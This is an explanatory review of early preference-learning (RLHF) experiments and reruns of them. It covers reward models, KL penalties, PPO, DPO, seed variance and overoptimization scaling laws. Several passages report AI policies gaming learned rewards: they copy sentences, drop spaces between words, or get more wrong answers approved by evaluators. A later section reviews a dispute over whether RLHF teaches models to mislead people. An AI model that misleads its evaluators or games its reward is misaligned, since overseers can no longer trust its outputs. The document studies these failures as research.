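# Which findings from early preference-learning experiments still hold for frontier models

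## What the experiments of 2017 to 2021 did and claimed

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system from people's choices between its outputs. A person compares two summaries of the same article, or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program learns to score outputs. The system is then trained by reinforcement learning, in which it produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kinds that score higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It later became a standard stage in turning language models, the networks that write text one word fragment (or "token") at a time, into chat assistants.

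Much of what engineers believe about preference learning comes from a handful of papers from 2017 to 2021, most of them by researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Those researchers worked with video games, simulated robots and language models that are small by today's standards. Their findings may not all apply equally well to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date.

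Preference learning is appealing because nobody has to write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would struggle to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple stand-in formula will often reward behavior that nobody wanted. The older alternative is to have the system imitate examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning for language models. But imitation needs somebody who can do the task well, and no human can demonstrate a backflip with the body of a one-legged robot, though most people can recognize a good one.

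### From choices to a trained model

The method has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimize a policy against the reward model.

In a preference comparison, the policy (the model in training) produces two or more outputs for the same input, and a paid labeler picks the best one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first tried scores out of ten, which would seem to carry more information. Comparisons avoid most of the problems with those scores: two good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8 and drifted as the policy changed.

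The timing of the labels also matters. Online labels are comparisons that people make of the policy's own outputs while it trains, whereas offline labels all exist before training starts.

The policy may need to practice on a million or more outputs, far more than people could judge. So the second step trains a reward model, a network that takes an input and an output and returns a single number, to stand in for the labelers. The link between numbers and choices is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person picks A is

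P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the odds of a win.

Suppose one summary scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73% of labelers would pick the first summary. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

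Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the picks. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the program averages this over the dataset. In the example, a labeler who picks the summary with 1.5 produces a loss of −log 0.73, about 0.31. A labeler who picks the other one produces a loss of about 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong.

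The papers vary the method in small ways. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose among four outputs, so their formula divides exp(r) for the chosen output by the sum of exp(r) over all four. Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up the scores of its moments. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip can't exceed 95%. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary and each team picked its own, so raw scores can't be compared across papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for example, set it so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

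In the third step the policy trains to earn a high score. For language models, the quantity to maximize is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here x is the input, y is the output, π(y | x) is the probability the policy now gives that output, ρ(y | x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a summary, the log ratio is about 2.3. With β at 0.05, the value in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty lowers that summary's reward by about 0.12 points.

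The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from its starting point, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. The larger of the two final policies in the 2020 work ended up 14 nats from its starting point. A typical summary was then about a million times as probable under the trained policy as under the original, an average increase of about a third per token over 48 tokens.

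The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy close to the kinds of outputs the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores become less reliable the further the policy moves from them. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. When the team removed it, the policy wrote loops of repeated words that the reward model scored highly.

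A coding error showed how separate the reward and the penalty are. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the error reversed the sign of both. The text stayed fluent, but training now favored whatever labelers would like least. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote little else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error after the run had finished.

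The usual optimization algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a batch of outputs, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect from each partial output. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. It caps how much any one update can gain by shifting these probabilities, hence "proximal". In the 2020 experiments, the whole reward came at the end of each summary, and each policy generated a million summaries during training.

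Best-of-n is a much simpler way to use a reward model. It draws n outputs from a policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. It needs no further training of the policy, only more computation for each answer. Its distance from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 nats for the best of 64 and only 5.2 for the best of 512. So best-of-n is a mild form of optimization, and PPO can move much further from the starting policy.

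Direct preference optimization (DPO) came later, in 2023, and none of the early experiments used it. It drops the separate reward model. The idea starts from a known fact about the penalized reward, which Ziegler and colleagues had used to check how close their policies came to the optimum: the best possible policy is proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). Solved for r, this says that the reward equals β log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the input. Two outputs for the same input share that term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

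P(A over B) = σ( β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B)) )

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with the same loss as before. In its basic form, it uses a fixed set of offline labels.

### The main experiments

Christiano and colleagues studied eight simulated robot tasks, such as getting a one-legged hopper to move to the right, and seven Atari video games, rather than language tasks. Each task had a true score, which the researchers hid from the policy and later used to measure its performance. In the games, they also covered the part of the screen that shows the points. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared clips one to two seconds long and were told to select the one "in which better things happen".

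Labeling and training happened at the same time. Three reward networks each predicted the labelers' choices, and people next labeled the clips on which the networks disagreed most. For comparison, the team also trained policies directly on the true score, and on the answers of a synthetic oracle, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true score. Training did not yet include a KL penalty. The policies began from random settings, so they had no useful starting behavior to preserve.

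The evidence from human labels is weaker than it looks in the graphs. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels average three or five runs. An author did the labeling on two of the robot tasks, and authors also gave the feedback for the best-known demonstration, in which the hopper learned to do backflips, a task with no built-in score.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. Their policy was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Two of their four tasks concerned style, and required the model to continue a passage from a book for about 24 tokens, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts on Reddit, where people often end a long post with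 a short version marked "TL;DR". Labelers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four candidates, so that they could compare more options for each source text they read.

The team ran online and offline versions of each kind of task. In the online version, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. For summaries, they compared their models with GPT-2 without fine-tuning, a model fine-tuned to imitate the dataset's human-written reference summaries, and a method that copies the first three sentences of the source. To have one task where they knew the true reward exactly, they also built a mock task in which a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews replaced the human labeler.

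The human evaluation results are weaker because the same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", since a high approval rate shows that the policy has learned to satisfy its labelers, but not whether they were judging what the researchers cared about.

To fix that, Stiennon and colleagues gave up continuous labeling and sent work out in large batches, retraining on all the data collected so far. They paid labelers by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room, checked their choices against the researchers' own, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing the original post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point confidence scale.

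The posts again came from Reddit. Filtering left 123,169, about two thirds of them on relationships, and kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length on the judgments. The policies had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and learned to imitate the reference summaries before any reinforcement learning. The main measure was the share of a policy's summaries that labelers preferred to the reference summaries.

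The team also ran several side experiments. They trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, varied β to see what happens as a policy optimizes harder, and tried the Reddit-trained policies on news articles without further training. The comparisons came from a changing mix of older and newer policies, best-of-n samples and references. The team chose this mix "in the spirit of exploratory research", and anyone who wants to repeat the work exactly has to account for how it changed.

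Four other papers extended the range of tasks and methods. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine games, mostly with a synthetic oracle, and also trained new agents against frozen reward models. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) summarized whole novels by having OpenAI's GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters summarize passages and then summarize the summaries. The same labelers wrote examples and made comparisons. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters to answer questions with a text-only web browser, and compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n using the same reward model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell,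 Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, used models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters to compare learning to rank examples by quality with imitating the good ones.

### Six claims

Boiled down, these papers left the field with six claims.

1. A few hundred to a few thousand comparisons are enough to teach a simple behavior, such as a robot's gait or a writing style.
2. Reward models predict human choices better, at a steady rate, with each doubling of their training data or their size.
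3. Labelers should judge the policy's current outputs during training, because a reward model that has seen only early outputs goes wrong later.
4. Training on comparisons gives outputs that people prefer to those of a model that imitates reference texts.
5. Optimizing against a fixed reward model first makes outputs better and then, past some point, makes them worse.
6. Policies pick up the shortcuts that labelers take, as when GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences because, in the view of OpenAI, copied summaries were quick to approve.

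The researchers were more confident in some of these claims than in others, and they partly disagreed about when to collect labels. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to run alongside training, whereas Ziegler and colleagues needed online labels only for summaries and found the process so awkward that they recommended collecting labels in batches. The claim that feedback has to run alongside training is also advice, so it can become outdated if somebody finds an easier way to get the same result, even if the original measurements were correct.

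The claim about imitation rests on an incomplete comparison. Stiennon and colleagues compared their policies with models trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts. A fair comparison would have spent the same number of labeler hours on writing careful example summaries, which the team said it could not afford. Wu and colleagues designed part of their book experiment to make that comparison.

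The harmful stretch described in claim 5 is called overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues saw it in human judgments, though on an earlier version of their reward model, and Ibarz and colleagues saw game scores collapse while the learned reward kept rising. Claim 5 has the most obvious bearing on safety because it implies that quality can fall unnoticed while the learned reward rises.

### What "still holds" can mean

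A claim can survive in three senses, and people who argue about old results often have different ones in mind.

A finding holds in the weakest sense if the effect still points in the same direction. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the number of comparisons. A year later, Nakano and colleagues found that it also rose on web-assisted answers, by about 1.8% per doubling.

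Whether the size of the effect held depends on how much of the difference one attributes to the change of task, and neither team presented its figure as a constant. For some purposes, though, only the size matters. For example, knowing that more labels are better does little to help a manager decide how many to buy.

A finding can also hold in the sense that the same result appears with current models, labelers and algorithms, which is a separate question from whether the effect is the same size. An exact rerun of the 2020 experiment, on the old data with models of the old scale, could reproduce every number without showing what happens in a frontier training run. A company's report on its newest model may show that overoptimization still occurs there but give no figure to compare with the old curve. Both would be evidence that the finding holds, but in different senses.

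The three central papers trained policies of at most 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the whole group had 175 billion. In 2026, anyone can download models with more than a trillion. Most of the early policies also learned one narrow task each, while a frontier model is trained on many tasks at once, so what it learns from one set of labels may help or harm its behavior on other tasks.

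In the early work on language, a learned reward model supplied nearly all of the reward signal. Much current training instead uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer. When training still uses a learned judge, another AI model often supplies some of the comparisons used to train it. Claims about how many human labels a task needs, or about the shortcuts hurried contractors take, need further argument before they can be applied to such training. The claim about overoptimization might still apply, because a unit test can also be a poor measure of what people want.

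The starting models also differ. GPT-2's training text contained no examples of chat assistants. Recent web text contains a great deal of their writing, so a model trained on it may need fewer comparisons regardless of how good the method is.

Finally, the work people are asked to judge has become much longer. A labeler in 2017 watched two seconds of a game, and one in 2020 read a Reddit post of at most 512 tokens and two summaries of a sentence or two. Frontier models in 2026 work for hours as agents, writing and running code, and no labeler can read all of that before choosing between two attempts. Wu and colleagues faced an early form of this problem with novels, and had to split the task into passages short enough to check. Nearly all the other human comparisons behind the six claims came from tasks where checking took little effort.

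## Attempts to rerun the early experiments

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) was the first work from outside OpenAI to openly reproduce the main results of the 2020 summarization work. The team, from the AI company Hugging Face and other groups, rebuilt the procedure from scratch. They returned to this older task because open-source programmers had struggled to copy OpenAI's later training of chat assistants. Small programming choices could ruin a run, each run took a long time, and checking one answer might mean reading 800 lines of code. Summaries of Reddit posts are short, and a bad one is usually easy to spot.

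### The summarization experiment, rebuilt

Huang and colleagues started from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They reused the reference summaries and human comparisons that OpenAI had released. They trained each size four times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the order of the data. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate (the size of each training step) for each stage of training, but Huang and colleagues used a single rate throughout, so careful tuning can't explain their results.

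The team began with the reward models. This table shows the share of comparisons in which a reward model picked the same summary as the labelers, or as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model the team used as an outside judge.

| Size | Agreement with people, Reddit posts | Agreement with people, news articles | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
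| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

Larger reward models predicted people's preferences better, as in 2020. The gain was about 2.2 points per doubling in size, close to the roughly 1.8 that Stiennon and colleagues measured. It was less steady than the old claim implies, falling from about 2.8 points per doubling for the first step up in size to 1.5 for the second, though three sizes are too few to fit a curve. The results in the news column are encouraging because these reward models had trained only on Reddit posts.

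The averages obscure large differences in accuracy. OpenAI had collected its comparisons in numbered batches, and the 1B reward models got 77% of one batch right but only 51% of another, which is about chance. They agreed with people 63% of the time but with GPT-3.5 less than half the time.

After reinforcement learning, the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons with the human-written references. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies both outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. But GPT-3.5 judged all these comparisons, while people judged those in 2020, so the percentages from the two experiments can't be compared directly. The rerun confirms the trend that larger models trained this way win more often.

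GPT-3.5 also chose longer summaries more often, and reinforcement learning made the summaries longer. To check whether length explained the wins, the team compared summaries of similar length. The policies trained on comparisons still beat those trained only to imitate reference summaries, at every length. The team could not tell whether GPT-3.5 favors length itself or whether the longer summaries were better.

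Two of the runs with the 1B model failed badly. Their policies ended about 50 and 85 nats from their starting points, compared with 14 for OpenAI's larger final policy, and they got more reward than the healthy runs even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to omit the spaces between words, producing summaries that began like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". These runs reproduced overoptimization in a new codebase with different starting models, and the decline in the text is clear even without human ratings.

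### Which details changed the outcome

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, several of which the 2020 paper left out or got wrong. For example, the 2020 paper has a typo in the formula for the reward model's starting weights, which is correct in OpenAI's code. For other details, the team had to infer what OpenAI had done from the behavior of the released model.

Many of the details concern how a summary ends. A language model ends its text by producing a special end token. Many programmers use the same token as filler, to pad short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Training ignores filler, so it also ignores the end token, and the model never learns to stop.

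The reward model also depends on the end token. It produces a score at every position in the text, but training only corrects the score at the end token, so the others are meaningless. In the rerun, those other scores were almost always negative. A summary with no end token has no valid score, so the team gave each one a fixed reward of −1, which also taught the policy to finish within the limit of 53 tokens.

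The team also disabled dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability of each token under the updated policy with its probability under the earlier one. With dropout on, the two differ even before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable too.

These explanations are convincing, but they are based mostly on reasoning about the code. Among the PPO details, the team tested only reward whitening by training with and without it. Whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, which keeps their spread similar throughout training. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often, but there was little difference at matched lengths. A seemingly minor implementation detail therefore changed the overall win rate, apparently by changing how much the policy wrote.

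The team also trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons in the same order. The scores implied by the DPO policies predicted people's choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. One suspected cause is that a reward model can change its score through one final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to express the same preference. The formula that connects the two methods describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach.

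### Why one run is not enough

Across the four seeds, the reward models' accuracy on Reddit posts varied by less than half a point, but the 1B policies trained against them ranged from usable to collapsed. A team with the budget for only one run might have reported either result.

The human-label curves from 2017 each come from a single run. One run is enough to show that a simulated robot can learn a backflip from human choices, since nobody expects a backflip to appear by luck. But it is weak evidence for smaller differences, such as whether human labels did slightly better or worse than synthetic ones on a particular game.

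In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models trained to solve math problems and found that chance variation can easily be mistaken for progress. They tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate the answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, AIME'24, has just 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

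Many reported gains from reinforcement learning were no larger than this noise. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten evaluations, one OpenRS model scored 28.9% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0% and also outscored that model on other tests. Averaging ten evaluations cuts random error by a factor of about three, which is enough to distinguish these two cases.

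Repeating the evaluation doesn't show what would happen if somebody repeated the training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for supervised fine-tuning with five seeds. Accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.8). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds, and the results differed by more than any change to the data or method had produced. But the seed can affect some behaviors and not others, since all three models wrote their reasoning in Greek every time, as intended.

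Some measurements are much steadier. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about rules with exceptions, eight models kept nearly the same scores over 20 random draws of the questions. The number of runs needed to support a claim depends on what is being measured and how large the effect is. The early papers rarely had enough runs to determine that number.

### The 2017 method with imperfect teachers

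In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) experimented again with the simulated robots, repeating each condition ten times. They reimplemented the method of Christiano and colleagues using PPO instead of the older algorithms, and compared it with PEBBLE, a newer method that reuses past experience to learn from fewer trials. Two tasks involved different kinds of walking, and two used a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into place.

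Human labels would have made so many runs too slow and expensive, so programs gave the answers. Lee and colleagues kept the perfect synthetic oracle of 2017 as one teacher and added five flawed ones:

- a noisy teacher, more likely to choose wrongly when two clips are close in quality;
- a careless teacher, who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- a short-sighted teacher, who gives more weight to the end of a clip;
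- a teacher who skips a pair when neither clip shows anything good;
- a teacher who calls similar clips equal.

Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct labels, including labels from the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties. On the harder walking task, these two teachers were even more useful than the perfect one, which had to pick a winner however small the difference. Both methods often did poorly with the noisy and careless teachers.

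The careless teacher in *B-Pref* is wrong twice as often as Christiano and colleagues allowed for, since they assumed that some answers would be random, and half of those would be right by chance. The reward models in *B-Pref* also did not account for the teacher's specific faults. *B-Pref* tried label smoothing, a standard way to keep a network from fitting its labels too closely, but it did not help.

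The early claim about how few comparisons a simple behavior needs still holds with a different algorithm and ten runs per condition, as long as the answers are reliable. If one answer in ten is wrong, the same number of comparisons may not be enough. People's mistakes may also be less random than a program's, and the effect of that difference is hard to predict from experiments with simulated teachers.

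Lee and colleagues tested two design choices from 2017. Asking about the clips on which the reward networks disagreed worked better than choosing clips at random, at least for PEBBLE on the harder walking task. Asking more questions early in training and fewer later made little difference on most tasks. The rerun was not an exact copy. Lee and colleagues let both methods explore freely before the first question, which the 2017 policies never did, and they used readings of the robot's position and movement rather than images, so the experiments are weak evidence about the Atari results.

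### An outside trial of the 2019 code

OpenAI released the code for its first language experiments in September 2019. That winter the independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, tried it on folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as ordinary text. Branwen started with a small GPT-2 model that could already produce such tunes, listened to pairs of them for about ten seconds each, and picked the better one. Branwen made 7,429 comparisons over 23 rounds of training and rating, which took more than 40 hours of listening.

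Branwen's attempt to rerun the experiment with music failed. In a final blind test, he preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44%. Most of the training runs had collapsed, with the policy repeating the same note or short phrase. Branwen had weakened the KL penalty because it seemed to prevent the model from trying anything new. Restoring the penalty delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

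One problem was a rule in OpenAI's code that gave a fixed reward of −1 to any text without a period in the right place, which was meant to make passages end at the end of a sentence. ABC tunes rarely contain periods, so every tune received the same score, and the policy had nothing to learn from until Branwen found the rule and removed it. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the rule in their paper, but it is easy to overlook when the task is English prose.

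The project still failed after the rule was removed, and there are several possible reasons. Branwen mainly suspected too few ratings, though OpenAI's style tasks had used only about 5,000. Each comparison may also have provided less information, because Branwen compared unrelated tunes, while OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same passage, which differ only in the part being judged. Branwen also trained on two home graphics cards, which meant cutting the number of outputs per PPO update from 512 to 18, and did not search systematically for better settings.

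The trial used one rater and changed many things at once, so it can't refute the 2019 results. It does show that a method's success can depend heavily on choices that suit the original task. A reader who knew only the claim that a few thousand comparisons can teach a style would not have expected the tunes to be slightly worse after three months of work.

### A dispute over misleading models

Early experiments found that policies pick up labelers' shortcuts. In a more worrying version of this, a policy learns to make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues set out to show this happening under standard training, with no prompt or reward designed to provoke it.

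One task was to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, trained from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team used two reward models, a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about these stories. The other task was programming. The team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check code with two or three simple tests.

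Human evaluators then judged the outputs, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. Training the model raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed the share of correct outputs. Evaluators also accepted more wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong story answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 points.

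*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) grew out of a plan to build on this work. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code on the story questions with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then noticed that each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model that Wen's team had released from before reinforcement learning already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

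The reason was that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, though Llama 2 can read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the question, and in about 86 to 88% of cases they did not. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was.

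For their corrected version, the critics gave the full story to both models. This required a policy with a longer context window, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing between two answers would give. The training curves in their appendix start at 36% and end at 70%. The critics don't reconcile the two sets of figures, but both show a large gain.

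Because the critics had changed three things, they ran a further test with the new model and prompts, but with the story again cut short and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the faulty inputs. This conflicts with the critics' claim that the missing text entirely caused the original decline. The older model or its prompts must have contributed, but the critics did not test which.

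Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the limited information as part of a realistic design, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. The team added that common training software also shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power of the frontier labs. It stood by its claim that the misleading behavior was unintended.

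The argument about limited time doesn't fit the experiment very well, though it is reasonable in itself. The human evaluators could at least skim the story, but the reward model didn't have it at all. Limited time also doesn't explain why the policy should see only the opening of a story, which a developer who wanted correct answers would treat as a bug. The part about stories is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, although the measurements of how people responded to these particular models may be sound.

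Much of the original work remains unchecked. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would judge the corrected model's answers more accurately. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the 24-point rise in false approval, even though that model was not given the story either. Each run on full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and the academic team could not afford many.

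The critics also ran no new training on the programming task. The code for that task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might push a policy toward dense code that people find hard to read, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger remaining evidence. Its reward also has some support, because passing the two easiest tests correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The critics also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products that learned from users' reactions.

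### What a rerun can settle

When Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code, they reproduced the original result along with its bug. Rerunning the same program mainly tests whether a result was due to chance. Huang and colleagues wrote a new program and began with different models, so a coding error at OpenAI is unlikely to explain the 2020 trend, unless they copied the error into their own program. But they reused OpenAI's comparisons, so if the 2020 labelers shared a bias, the new reward models learned it too, and the rerun was unlikely to expose it.

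The rerun also used policies much smaller than frontier models. A model with a trillion parameters is about 145 times as large as the largest policy Huang and colleagues trained and a thousand times as large as the smallest. They reported collapse only in the smallest, at 1 billion parameters. Perhaps larger policies resist overoptimization, or perhaps these runs did not push them far enough. To find out, researchers would have to train many policies of different sizes past the point of collapse and measure their true quality along the way. That would take more human labels than any of these teams could have afforded.

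## Experiments with a simulated judge

Stiennon and colleagues did once pay people to judge policies optimized well past the point of collapse. They used PPO to train a series of policies against an earlier version of their 1.3B reward model, which had been trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and weakened the KL penalty from one policy to the next. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings lagged behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Among the most heavily optimized policies, higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less.

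Policies trained on this reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from their starting point. The most extreme policy, whose summaries the team printed in an appendix, was 250 nats away. The optimized summaries in the reward model's training data came from policies at most about 3 nats from the starting point, so its scores at 250 nats were extrapolation.

The problem also occurs with metrics that aren't learned. The team picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Human ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when the team picked summaries with a reward model.

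The 2020 graph shows that the decline happens, but an engineer also wants to know how far a policy can safely move, and whether a larger reward model or more labels would extend that distance. Measuring each policy's win rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 comparisons, so later researchers mostly stopped using human judges.

### A large reward model in place of people

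Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for its instruction-following model InstructGPT. The researchers treated its scores as the truth, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and measured the gold score at every stage, which required only computing time.

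The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues left out two smaller ones that did barely better than chance. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and 90,000 of those were used for training. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters, were first trained to imitate human-written answers, and responded to a broad mix of written instructions. The team used a KL penalty only when studying it. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

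The labels were cleaner than any people produce, because the answer with the higher gold score always won, however small the margin. When the team tried adding some randomness to the labels, the results were noisier, and they went back to the clean labels.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The gold score rose and then fell in a regular way. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The curves that fitted best were

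best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gold score and log is the natural logarithm. The two coefficients depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality climbs at first and β how quickly the climb turns into a decline.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance of the peak, as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and so four times its KL divergence.

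Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, numbers invented for the example. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. The formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n converts these distances into numbers of samples:

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

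With this reward model, drawing more than about 150 answers per question would make the results worse, but it would take 24 million to lose the whole gain.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score peaks at βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and falls back to zero at 148 nats. The decline is gentler than for best-of-n because the score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak instead of four times.

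Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their later result at n = 60,000 well. Such advance predictions are rare in this literature, but this one extrapolated less far than the sample counts suggest, since multiplying the samples by 60 increases d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The test of the reinforcement-learning formula was easier because the team fitted it to the early part of curves they already had and checked it against the rest. That formula also can't be right near the start of the curve, where its slope is infinite. The team tried versions without that flaw, but these either predicted the later part of the curve worse or needed an extra coefficient.

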